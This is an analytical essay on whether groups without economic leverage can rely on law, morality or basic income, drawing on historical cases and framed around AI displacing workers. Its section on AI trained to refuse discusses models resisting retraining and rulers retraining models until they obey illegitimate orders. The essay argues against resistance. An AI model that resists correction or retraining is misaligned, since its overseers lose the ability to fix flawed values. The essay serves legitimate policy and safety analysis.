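The army can't be the whole explanation, since the settler population grew about tenfold between 1790 and 1870 and railways brought settlers into the Plains. The count of treaties is also an imperfect measure of peaceful bargaining. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented having no say in it, and the government went on acquiring land by statute and executive order. But the content of the treaties supports the same conclusion as the count. *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling's analysis of their wording, found that the terms grew harsher over the nineteenth century.

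American courts gave settlers predictable rules and more secure land titles by narrowing Native nations' rights to land they already held. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), two parties claimed the same land in Illinois, one through a purchase from Native nations and the other through a purchase from the federal government. The Supreme Court ruled for the government's buyer and held that the nations had only a right to occupy their land and could not sell it to private buyers.

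Public alarm and respect for the law gave the Cherokee some help, but not enough to prevent their removal. Many white Americans opposed the Indian Removal Act of 1830, though few white voters had reason to fear that the government would force them out too. The Act passed the House by only a handful of votes. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia and President Andrew Jackson continued to pursue removal. In 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

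In the early 1850s, more than 100 Native nations in California signed treaties in which they gave up about 66 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without payment.

Courts upheld some treaty rights much later. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to as much as half of the salmon catch. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation for the purposes of criminal law. Native nations were still far too weak to force either result, although by then they had votes, organizations and good lawyers. Written rights can evidently survive a very long time without enforcement, but the later rulings did not help the people who had lost their homes in the meantime.

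*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) suggests that the fate of Indigenous societies under colonialism may be a better guide to the worst effects of AI than earlier waves of automation. It presents this outcome as extreme and unlikely. Settlers mostly didn't regard Native people as fellow citizens, whereas most people who lost their jobs to AI would be citizens of the state deciding what to do about them, and many would have relatives in its government.

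The case is also a problem for Thompson's argument that a much stronger party does its worst only when its victims can't punish it, can't leave, and can't interest it in what they will produce later. The United States was patient enough to plan railways and survey land decades ahead. But it wanted the land itself, not what Native people would produce on it, so its patience gave it no reason to spare them.

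### Privileges that outlived their purpose

Europe's aristocrats did much better after their rulers stopped needing them. Medieval English lords held land from the king in return for supplying knights. By the seventeenth century this obligation had turned into irregular fees, and in 1660 Parliament abolished it. The lords kept the land, and a tax on beer and other drinks replaced the Crown's lost income. Two centuries later, roughly 7,000 people still owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom.

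Landowners dominated Parliament for most of that time, so their survival while they held power is weak evidence that law protects people without leverage. The better evidence comes from the twentieth century, after they had lost control. Governments taxed large estates heavily when the owner died, and many families sold their estates, but no government confiscated the land outright. Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England. Weingast's argument may help explain this. Factory owners and homeowners hold their property under the same laws as a duke, so seizing the duke's land would have worried them too.

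Alexis de Tocqueville argued in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) that French nobles kept their tax exemptions and feudal dues after royal officials had taken over governing the countryside. Peasants came to see these privileges as unearned. Revolutionaries began abolishing them in August 1789 and canceled the last feudal dues without compensation in 1793. Ordinary landownership, which nobles shared with millions of commoners, survived the Revolution much better.

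Carvalho cites Japan's samurai as a group that lost its position along with its function, once conscripts with modern rifles could beat the most skilled swordsmen. The government introduced conscription in 1873. Three years later it replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with bonds, which paid most of them far less. When some of them rebelled in 1877, a largely conscript army defeated them.

On this evidence, people who lose their economic value would be safest relying on rights that powerful people also use. A pension fund's shares have the same legal form as a billionaire's, so a court would find it awkward to protect one and not the other. A special payment for people without jobs would be easier to abolish, as the samurai's stipends were. This offers some reassurance to people who own property, but much less to people whose main asset was their labor.

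### How long written rules last

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). About half last less than 19 years. That is equivalent to each constitution having around a 3.6% chance of ending each year, and at that rate fewer than 3% would last 100 years. Constitutions in Western Europe last longer than average, and the American one is well over 200 years old.

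A new constitution may keep the rights in the one it replaces, and a constitution that stays in force may be disobeyed, as the disenfranchisement of Black Southerners under the Fifteenth Amendment showed. But Elkins and his co-authors also found that constitutions last longer if more groups help to write them and if they are reasonably easy to amend. A group that helped to write a constitution has something to lose if it is replaced. This fits Weingast's theory, and suggests that people should take part in the drafting while others still have a reason to include them.

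In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared the rights in countries' constitutions with how their governments behaved. Bans on torture and guarantees of free speech made little or no detectable difference on average. The rights to form unions and political parties and to practice a religion did seem to help. Chilton and Versteeg argue that this is because these rights belong to organizations. When a government violates these rights, a union or a church already has members, money and a motive to fight back, while a torture victim is often alone.

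The contrast between union rights and torture bans is fairly good evidence that organization matters. Governments that already respect unions may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions, which could explain some of the apparent benefit of those rights. But governments that dislike torture should also be more likely to ban it, and torture bans don't show the same benefit.

Chilton and Versteeg's finding counts against the idea that law can replace leverage, because the rights that work best come with some leverage. It also offers some hope, because not all of that leverage depends on work. Churches and political parties, unlike unions, can organize people who don't have jobs.

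### AI systems trained to refuse

If machines take over from soldiers and officials, developers could try to give the machines something like a conscience. Anthropic attempts this in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which it published in January 2026 to guide the training of its Claude models. The document points out that people who seized power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such power grabs have needed. Just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

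Claude is supposed to judge attempts to gain power by their legitimacy, which is a broader standard than legality. This means considering whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Askell and Carlsmith note that laws could change in ways that allow dangerous concentrations of power, and they don't want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on what the law requires. Helping with the most flagrant power grabs is on a short list of things Claude should never do, whatever the argument for it.

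An AI system could be better than a soldier at refusing orders. It has no family for a ruler to threaten, and if one copy refuses, the other copies probably will too. The ruler couldn't count on finding a more obedient replacement, the way China's leaders found more obedient troops in 1989.

But a ruler could change the system itself. A developer can retrain one model and install it everywhere, whereas an army can't give 200,000 soldiers new values overnight. The ruler can also test the model in private and try again if it refuses, while a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire in a public square may not get a second attempt. If each attempt to retrain the model or disguise the order has an independent 20% chance of making it obey, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 89%.

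Training a model to resist retraining would close this gap but create a more dangerous one. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct it, even when it is confident that it is right, because imperfect training could give it bad values without anybody noticing. Claude may still decline to take part in something. Accepting correction seems right while nobody can reliably check what a model values, but it also means that the model's refusals last only as long as whoever controls its training wants them to.

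Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object to the document on similar grounds in *The Code Is Not the Law*. Under a state's constitution, different people write, enforce and interpret the law, but Anthropic does all three itself and can change the text whenever it likes. North and Weingast made a similar point about monarchs in research that PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarizes. They argued that a rule works very differently when the ruler can easily revise it than when he can't.

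The other main criticism is that the document doesn't cover the uses where refusal would matter most. It applies to Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it. Klaassen and Schroeder cite Anthropic's court filings, which describe the government version as less likely to refuse requests that civilians couldn't make. Abiri (2026) concludes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that even a thoughtful company document can't restrain a state, and that public institutions should decide what AI systems must refuse.

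### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a state would accept even narrow limits from an AI supplier. Anthropic's contracts barred the American military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts should allow any lawful use, and on February 24 gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk. His department then ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

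According to Abiri, no American company had received that label before. The military was still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran that March because it had built the model too deeply into its classified systems to remove it quickly. Anthropic was hard to replace but still didn't get its terms, perhaps because the government expected to find other suppliers soon.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down measures that included a parallel supply chain label. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her ruling the military may choose another supplier if it dislikes Anthropic's terms, but it may not punish the company for refusing, for example by telling contractors to stop unrelated business with it.

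On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, 2–1, a separate exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain that was based on a different law. The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national security risk, Bot Mutiny reports. Lawyers have since advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

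On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not granted a rehearing by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would. The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

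The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over a contract, so it didn't test whether a trained model would refuse an order. It also wasn't about illegal orders, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic is a rich company with excellent lawyers, so its partial success in court is weak evidence of how people without leverage would fare.

The government's argument also has merit. Few armies would buy rifles that the manufacturer could switch off, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide military policy. This objection would be stronger against a model that judged, in the middle of an operation, whether its orders were legitimate. A state that won't accept two written restrictions from a supplier is unlikely to buy such a model voluntarily.

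A legislature could answer the objection about authority by requiring military AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders, such as firing on peaceful protesters or arresting members of parliament. The government would then be following its country's law instead of a company's policy. But someone outside the executive would have to test the models and approve every retraining. Otherwise, an official who wanted a more obedient version could have one made.

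## Moral progress for groups without leverage

A law that makes military AI refuse unlawful orders lasts only as long as legislators want to keep it. If most people could no longer help or hurt those legislators, conviction would have to be their main reason for keeping it. Britain's campaign against slavery is the most famous case of a state apparently acting on conviction at great expense. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in its Caribbean colonies. Until 1867, British governments also tried to stop other countries from shipping slaves across the Atlantic. The slaves had no votes, and their owners held them by force.

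### Did slavery stop paying?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer worth keeping. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, Williams thought the sugar colonies had been declining since the American War of Independence because of poor soil, debt and inefficient labor. They survived by selling to a protected British market, which they oversupplied. He admired the abolitionists' propaganda but held that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation".

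Seymour Drescher replied to Williams in *Econocide* (1977), his word for a country destroying a valuable part of its own economy. Using the kind of trade statistics Williams had used, he showed that British trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The region's share of Britain's overseas trade was highest in the years around abolition. At that time British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, and their long decline began only after Parliament cut off their supply of new slaves.

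The economic explanation may be partly right. Ryden, in *West Indian slavery and British abolition, 1783-1807*, argues that a faltering sugar economy after 1799 tipped the balance in favor of abolition. That could help explain why a bill that had failed many times passed in 1807, but not why Britain kept campaigning against the slave trade for sixty years while Cuba and Brazil took over its markets.

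The historian David Eltis agrees that slavery was profitable but offers a subtler economic explanation, pointing out that British employers were changing their minds about free workers. Earlier writers had recommended low wages, and some had even recommended enslaving beggars. By the late eighteenth century, employers were learning that people who earned wages and wanted to buy things worked harder and were good customers. If this helped make slavery look wrong, the moral conviction came partly from an economy that needed free people.

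### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost the country about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 British people also died, most of them sailors who caught tropical diseases. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.33% of national income in development aid between 1975 and 1996, and Norway, the most generous, gave 1%.

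Most of the 1.8% is business that British firms lost. The largest items are the slave trade, at 0.55% of national income, and exports to the West Indies, at 0.54%. Higher sugar prices cost consumers 0.24%. Parliament's £20 million compensation to slave owners accounts for only 0.09%, and naval and diplomatic costs for 0.05%. (The items in the published table add up to 1.95%, not the stated total of 1.78%.) The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much trade Britain would otherwise have kept, which nobody can know precisely. Giving up money made from a crime is also a different kind of sacrifice from giving money away. But people at the time did expect abolition to cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade while acknowledging that ending it would hurt their exports to Africa.

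Results came slowly. At the campaign's height, more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly. The largest drop came after Brazil outlawed the trade in 1850. British warships had entered Brazilian harbors that summer and burned slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape count the law as a British achievement, so they credit Britain with ending about 80% of the trade.

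### How a minority got its way

By the middle of the eighteenth century, many Britons disapproved of slavery but did nothing about it. Those who acted were mainly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Kaufmann and Pape argue that concern for Africans was only part of the Dissenters' motive. Dissenters resented paying tithes to a church they didn't belong to, and saw slave owners, bishops and aristocrats as a single corrupt establishment. They also feared that God would punish England for slavery, and some saw the loss of the American colonies as a sign that he already had.

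At first Dissenters had few votes, but they organized petitions for abolition, which about 390,000 people signed in 1791–92, equal to nearly a fifth of adult men. The conservatives who dominated Parliament eventually found abolition the safest reform to concede, because most of its effects would fall overseas. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, which was usually more than the gap in vote share between the two main parties.

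Suppose 21 of 100 voters are Dissenters. The other 79 split 43 to 36 for the Tories, and the Dissenters split 17 to 4 for the Whigs, so the Whigs win 53 to 47. If four Dissenters switch sides over slavery, the Whigs lose 49 to 51. So four voters who care most about slaves in Jamaica can decide who governs. In 1841 the Whig government fell after it proposed to stop favoring colonial sugar over cheaper, slave-grown sugar from abroad.

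Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who don't share a moral cause adopt it to win over people who do. They built the theory from this one case, so the case can't test it. But the theory explains the limits of Britain's commitment quite well. In 1846, after demand for cheap sugar had become a mass movement, Parliament removed the preference for colonial sugar, and slave imports into Cuba and Brazil rose. The compensation money also went only to the owners, not the slaves, partly because members of Parliament didn't want to set a precedent for taking property.

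### Revolts in Haiti and Jamaica

Enslaved people had some power of their own. In 1791 they rose up in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. They defeated the armies that France and Britain sent against them and founded Haiti in 1804, without depending on anyone else's conscience. The revolt had a mixed effect on British politics. Abolitionists could argue that every new shipload of captives made another such revolt more likely. But Haiti's exit from the sugar trade left more of the market to British planters, and a general fear of revolution made conservatives resist reform for more than a decade.

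The link is clearer for Jamaica. In December 1831 enslaved people there began the Baptist War, a revolt that damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, reports that troops and militia killed around 500 people. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* reports that around 900 enslaved people died and more than 300 others were executed. The authorities hanged the leader, Samuel Sharpe, in May 1832, and a week later Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition. Ward states that Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833 to prevent more disorder.

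The revolt and the British campaign helped each other. Ward finds no sign that conditions in Jamaica had been generally getting worse, and links the revolt's timing to news that British abolitionists had begun demanding immediate freedom. Many slaves concluded that freedom was theirs to take. White militias then burned Baptist and Methodist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries, which outraged the voters who were about to gain influence in Parliament. Abolition therefore came from leverage as well as conviction, since the slaves could make slavery more expensive to enforce and their allies could bring down a government.

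### Children

Children can't vote or organize a union, but most have parents who can. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited older children's hours. Evangelical Tories led the campaign in Parliament, and adult mill workers supported it in large numbers. Some of those workers hoped the limits would shorten their own day too, because mills were hard to run without children. In *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005), Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti argue that unskilled adults support such laws when they compete with children for jobs and oppose them when their families live on children's wages. The cost of the 1833 act fell on employers and poor families, and some of its advocates gained.

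The gains have mostly lasted, though not everywhere. UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025) reports that the number of child laborers has fallen by almost half since 2000. The number rose between 2016 and 2020 before falling again, and the world missed its target of ending child labor by 2025. In the United States, Arkansas and Iowa loosened their rules on teenage work in 2023.

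Children are a weak test of whether powerless groups can rely on other people's moral convictions, because states and employers will need them as adults. If AI removed that need, children would still have their parents' love, but the parents might have no more influence than their children.

### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Many people with severe cognitive disabilities will never work, vote or join a protest. Many countries still spend money on their legal rights, even in hard economic times. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell cite this spending as evidence that morality doesn't reduce to bargaining. The spending is hard to explain as an exchange, because the people it helps can never repay it or make trouble if it stops.

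In the United States, parents did much to win those rights. A parents' association sued Pennsylvania in 1971 over children its schools had turned away. Four years later Congress required public schools to educate all disabled children, about a million of whom had been getting no schooling. Parents also sued over Willowbrook, a New York institution where more than 5,000 people lived in filth and overcrowding. It closed in 1987. The number of people in large state institutions for the intellectually disabled fell from about 195,000 in 1967 to fewer than 20,000 half a century later. Taxpayers bear most of the cost of care, and families provide a great deal of unpaid care.

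These gains have lasted about fifty years, but the history before them is much worse. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them because officials considered them "feebleminded". In Germany, Nazi propaganda told taxpayers how much each disabled person cost them, and in 1940 and 1941 doctors gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people. Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from his pulpit in August 1941, and Hitler stopped the gassing that month. The regime needed Catholic support for the war, so the protest probably contributed to his decision, but doctors went on killing patients less openly by starvation and drugs. Although the victims had advocates with some power, help came late and did not end the killing.

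### Farmed animals

Farmed animals are the clearest example of a group without leverage, because they can't bargain, revolt or grow up to vote, and they have no relatives who can vote. People breed and kill them because they are economically valuable. Buchanan and Powell argue that laws protecting these animals must reflect moral concern, since the laws cost money and don't serve their supporters' interests.

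Many such laws now exist. The European Union banned the smallest cages for laying hens from 2012, and about fifteen US states restrict some form of close confinement. In 2018 nearly 63% of California's voters backed Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. Californians have paid for it themselves, as the pork cuts it covers rose in price by about 20%. By 2024 roughly 40% of American laying hens lived outside cages, up from under 10% a decade earlier.

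Meanwhile, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times as many as in 1961, and most are chickens raised in crowded sheds. The US Humane Slaughter Act, one of Buchanan and Powell's examples, doesn't cover poultry, so it leaves out well over 90% of the animals that American slaughterhouses kill. The European Commission promised to propose a general ban on cages by the end of 2023 but missed the deadline.

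Moral concern for animals is real, but so far it has won them only slightly better conditions in a system that harms far more of them than before. Advocates have done best where a reform raised food prices only a little, and they have hardly slowed the growth in meat production.

### People who depend on foreign aid

Foreign aid helps people who can't vote in the country that pays. In 2003 President George W. Bush started PEPFAR, an American program that pays for HIV treatment, mostly in Africa. Evangelical Christians and AIDS activists lobbied for it. The US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. Foreign aid as a whole made up only about 1% of the federal budget.

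In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid. By March it had canceled 83% of the programs run by USAID, the main American aid agency, and in July it closed USAID. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that year that the cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five. They extrapolated from a past association between aid and death rates and assumed that nobody would replace the money, so the true figure could be well below their estimate. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used program records instead and estimated that American aid had been saving roughly 3.3 million lives a year.

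Recipients of US aid could do almost nothing to stop the cuts. American supporters saved a little of the funding in July 2025, when senators removed a planned $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a larger package. Programs that had run for more than twenty years with support from both parties still depended on who held power in Washington.

### Morality as a luxury

Buchanan and Powell offer an explanation for both the progress and the reversals. They compare human morality to the armor of certain water fleas, which grow spines and helmets only if they detect predators while developing. Armor takes resources to grow, so the fleas do better without it in safe water. Buchanan and Powell argue that people similarly tend to limit moral concern to their own group when they grow up with signs of danger from outsiders, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. Where such signs are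 rare, concern can extend to strangers and animals. They call this wider concern a "luxury good", meaning that it becomes common and stable only in favorable conditions.

Buchanan and Powell claim only that safety and plenty make such concern possible. It can shrink again if conditions get worse or if people come to believe they have. They stress that leaders can produce this belief deliberately. Nazi Germany's official manual for teachers, for instance, told them to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades".

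British abolition fits the theory only in part. Parliament passed the 1807 ban after the danger of invasion and revolution had receded, as the theory would predict. But it voted for emancipation in 1833 just after a depression, rural riots and a political crisis that made many people fear revolution. Foreign aid is also a mixed case. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defense, which looks like a response to danger. But the United States made much deeper cuts when it was richer than ever.

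Some of the evidence for the theory is less comforting than Buchanan and Powell make it sound. They cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger rejects the offer. People from societies with well-developed markets made much fairer offers. Buchanan and Powell attribute this to trade, through which people learn to see strangers as useful partners instead of threats. If so, people became kinder to strangers partly because they needed them. In an economy run by AI, people could be extremely safe and rich and still stop learning to see strangers this way.

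### If everyone needs an advocate

In nearly all of these cases, the group gained because people with power took up its cause. The main exception is Haiti, whose people won by fighting. Among the advocates, Dissenters had votes, parents could sue, and California's animal advocates could put a question on the ballot. Their power depended on their being citizens, taxpayers, workers and customers of institutions that needed them.

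If most people lost leverage at once, most advocates would lose it too. A Methodist shopkeeper in Leeds could help a slave in Jamaica because politicians needed the shopkeeper's vote. If the shopkeeper were also dispensable, both would have to rely on whoever still owned the machines or commanded the police.

The owners might be better advocates for people who own little than the cases above suggest. At first, nearly every owner would have friends and relatives who owned little, and would remember living among them as equals. The groups in these cases seem to have done better when their advocates were close to them. Children and disabled people have families among the voters and have mostly kept their gains, while foreigners and animals have done worse. Four groups are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that protection could weaken over generations as the owners' descendants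 know fewer people outside their own class.

### Would great wealth make generosity cheap?

The strongest reason for hope is that helping everyone might cost almost nothing. Suppose that giving every person a comfortable life would take 30% of what the world produces today. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and prices didn't change, it would take 0.3%. That is less than rich countries gave in aid in the late twentieth century, and about a sixth of what Kaufmann and Pape think Britain sacrificed every year to fight the slave trade. A few generous owners would be enough, since people with 3% of the world's income could support everybody by giving away a tenth of it.

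Competition would not necessarily ruin such donors. If giving slowed the growth of their wealth to 18% a year while other owners' wealth grew by 20%, their wealth would take about 40 years to halve relative to the others'. Their gifts would still grow every year in absolute terms.

Generosity is already cheap, and people still don't give enough. Giving $3 a day to everyone who now lives on less than that would cost about half a percent of world output, not counting the cost of reaching them. Most of the money would have to go to foreigners, though, and rich countries spend far more on their own citizens. Whether the owners of AI treated everyone else as fellow citizens or as foreigners could matter more than how rich the owners were.

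Money also solves only part of the problem. One generous person can feed a thousand others without anyone's agreement, but protecting them from harm requires everyone else to refrain from harming them, or someone strong enough to make everyone refrain. Vegetarians can pay for animal sanctuaries and refuse to buy meat, but their neighbors still eat chicken. Similarly, donors could send people money while other owners bought up the land those people lived on. To stop that, the donors would need enough power to pass and enforce a law.

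## Unconditional income: leverage or dependence

Donors with enough power to pass a law could replace their voluntary giving with a legally required payment to everyone, including people whose work nobody needs. Many plans for an economy run by AI include such a payment. Supporters think a secure income lets people refuse what others demand of them. Critics reply that people who live on the payment can't risk offending whoever provides it.

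### The power to say no

The philosopher Karl Widerquist argues for the supporters' view in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013). Most people own too little land or capital to live on, and the law keeps them from using what others own, so they have to work for some owner. Widerquist considers them unfree even if they can choose which one. An unconditional income that covered basic needs would give them what he calls "the power to say no". They could turn down dangerous or degrading work, and they could strike for longer because they could still buy food.

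In the leverage formula, a basic income raises the chance that strikers hold together, which adds a lot of leverage for workers whom employers still need and very little for anyone else. Suppose a full strike would cost employers 100, substitutes can offset 20% of that loss, and the income raises the chance of holding together from 30% to 60%. The value of the strike threat then rises from 24 to 48. If machines can offset 95% of the loss, the same income raises it only from 1.5 to 3.

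The political theorist Alex Gourevitch makes a related criticism in *The Limits of a Basic Income* (2016) and, with Lucas Stanczyk, in *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018). Workers have collective power because they can stop production together. A basic income helps each of them quit, but quitting doesn't give them a say in how the economy runs. An income generous enough to live on would also cost owners so much that only a strong labor movement could win it, so the movement can't depend on that income for its strength. This criticism seems right about strikes but is less convincing about politics, since retired people have defended their pensions without any role in production, though they had working relatives on their side.

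There is little direct evidence that people use a secure income to refuse work. OpenResearch, a research group, gave 1,000 low-income adults in the United States $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. People who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, according to The 19th (2024), and some chose different kinds of jobs. They also came to see work as more important, OpenResearch reports. The trial couldn't show whether such payments strengthen strikes, because the recipients mostly worked for different employers.

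### Dependence on the state

Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution would shift the burden of alignment from the economy to the state. People would no longer need the economy to value their work, but they would need the government to keep paying them, and the government would face its own pressures to stop acting on what they want. Citizens have some hold over a government they fund through taxes, but a government that instead hands out wealth produced by AI gains economic leverage over them.

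Suppose a household earns 60 and pays 15 in tax. If it stops cooperating, the government loses 15. If the household instead earns nothing and receives 30 from the government, ending the payment saves the government 30 and leaves the household with no income.

One reply is that everyone already depends on the state, even billionaires. What matters is how easily the state can use that dependence against a particular person. Suppose someone receives a payment *B*, and opposing the government carries a chance *d* of losing it. Someone to whom opposition is worth *x* will risk it only if

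*x > dB.*

Suppose opposition is worth *x* = 2 to a recipient whose payment is *B* = 10, and *d* is the chance of losing the payment by opposing. If an official can stop payments at will and *d* = 0.5, opposition costs 5 on average, so the recipient keeps quiet. If the rules leave officials almost no discretion and *d* = 0.05, it costs only 0.5, so the recipient speaks up. But if the payment grows to 60 because wages have disappeared, the same 0.05 risk costs 3, and the recipient keeps quiet again. The more of their income people get from one source, the less discretion anyone can safely have over it.

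Equal payments to everyone make it hard to punish individuals. A government could still threaten to cut everyone's payment at once, though in a democracy that threat would be dangerous to make.

### Water cisterns in Brazil

The best experimental evidence on this kind of dependence comes from the dry northeast of Brazil, where many poor people ask local politicians for water, medicine and other help, and give political support in return. In the 2012 election year, about a fifth of the people in one survey made such a request, and politicians granted roughly half. Because the ballot is secret, many people show their loyalty by putting up a candidate's flag or banner. They did this more where the drought was worse.

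Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, tested what happens when such people become more secure. They worked with a nonprofit that builds household cisterns, which cost about $1,000 each and hold up to 16,000 liters of rainwater or trucked water. They grouped 1,308 households without reliable drinking water into 425 neighborhood clusters and, with no input from local politicians, chose at random which clusters would get cisterns.

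People in the chosen clusters were 3.0 percentage points less likely to ask a politician for private help, a fall of 17%. The result held when Bobonis and colleagues left out requests for water, so people had also become less likely to ask for other things. The whole effect came from people who probably had an ongoing relationship of this kind with a politician. They were 10.9 points less likely to ask, a fall of 38%, and the drop in requests continued into the year after the election. These figures probably understate the effect of a cistern, because by late 2012 only two thirds of the chosen households had one, and a fifth of the others had one too.

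Cisterns also reduced the chance of voting for a mayor seeking reelection by an estimated 10.1 percentage points. Bobonis and colleagues couldn't see individual votes, so they compared voting machines in the same polling place that served different numbers of people from the chosen clusters. Each machine recorded about 260 valid votes for mayor, only a few of them from people in the trial, so the exact figure is less certain than the fall in requests.

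Ma, Monpetit and Nordstrom later reproduced the main results but questioned whether the effect was concentrated among politicians' clients, since this depends on how one defines a client. In their *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*, Bobonis and colleagues argue that it was, even under a stricter definition.

The trial supports Widerquist's claim that security makes people more independent, but it also fits the critics' view. A cistern belongs to the household, and no mayor can turn it off. If the mayor had instead sent the same amount of water by truck every month, people might have become more dependent on the mayor.

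### Cash, turnout and gratitude

A payment from the state can also make people more politically active. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month without conditions. Other unemployed people got about the same amount in ordinary benefits, which they lost if they found a job and could lose if they stopped looking for one. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen found in *Policy feedback and voter turnout* that the unconditional payment raised turnout in local elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36%. The effect persisted in national elections after the payments ended.

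Only recipients who found work had extra money, because they kept the payment on top of their wages, yet their turnout didn't rise. Hirvonen and colleagues therefore think the lack of conditions mattered more than the cash. Recipients trusted politics more and felt more able to influence it. Comparing people who found jobs with people who didn't is less reliable than comparing the original random groups, but the finding fits the idea that officials' discretion makes recipients feel powerless.

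Casino payments in North Carolina affected voting more slowly. The Eastern Cherokee opened a casino in the 1990s and paid part of the profits to every adult member of the tribe. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) followed local families before and after the payments began, including families outside the tribe who received nothing. Parents voted no more than before. But among children from poorer families, payments averaging about $4,700 a year raised turnout in adulthood by 8–20 percentage points, according to the 2018 working paper, *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*. One possible reason is that more of these children finished high school on time. If so, some of the political benefit came through schooling, which an economy that didn't need graduates might not provide.

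The OpenResearch payments had almost no political effect. Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found no change in turnout, trust in government or support for democracy. They could rule out an increase in turnout as large as the usual gap between people whose incomes differ by the amount of the payments. But recipients came to like their state's governor slightly more, although the money came from nonprofits. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests this was because they were in a better mood.

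Voters may reward politicians more when the government really is the payer. In Uruguay, Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared households just poor enough for a new cash program with households just above the limit. Qualifying households were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favor the government. In Uganda, by contrast, Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala found that young people who won government grants to start businesses became more likely to support the opposition. The Ugandans received a single grant they could turn into their own business, while the Uruguayans relied on a monthly payment.

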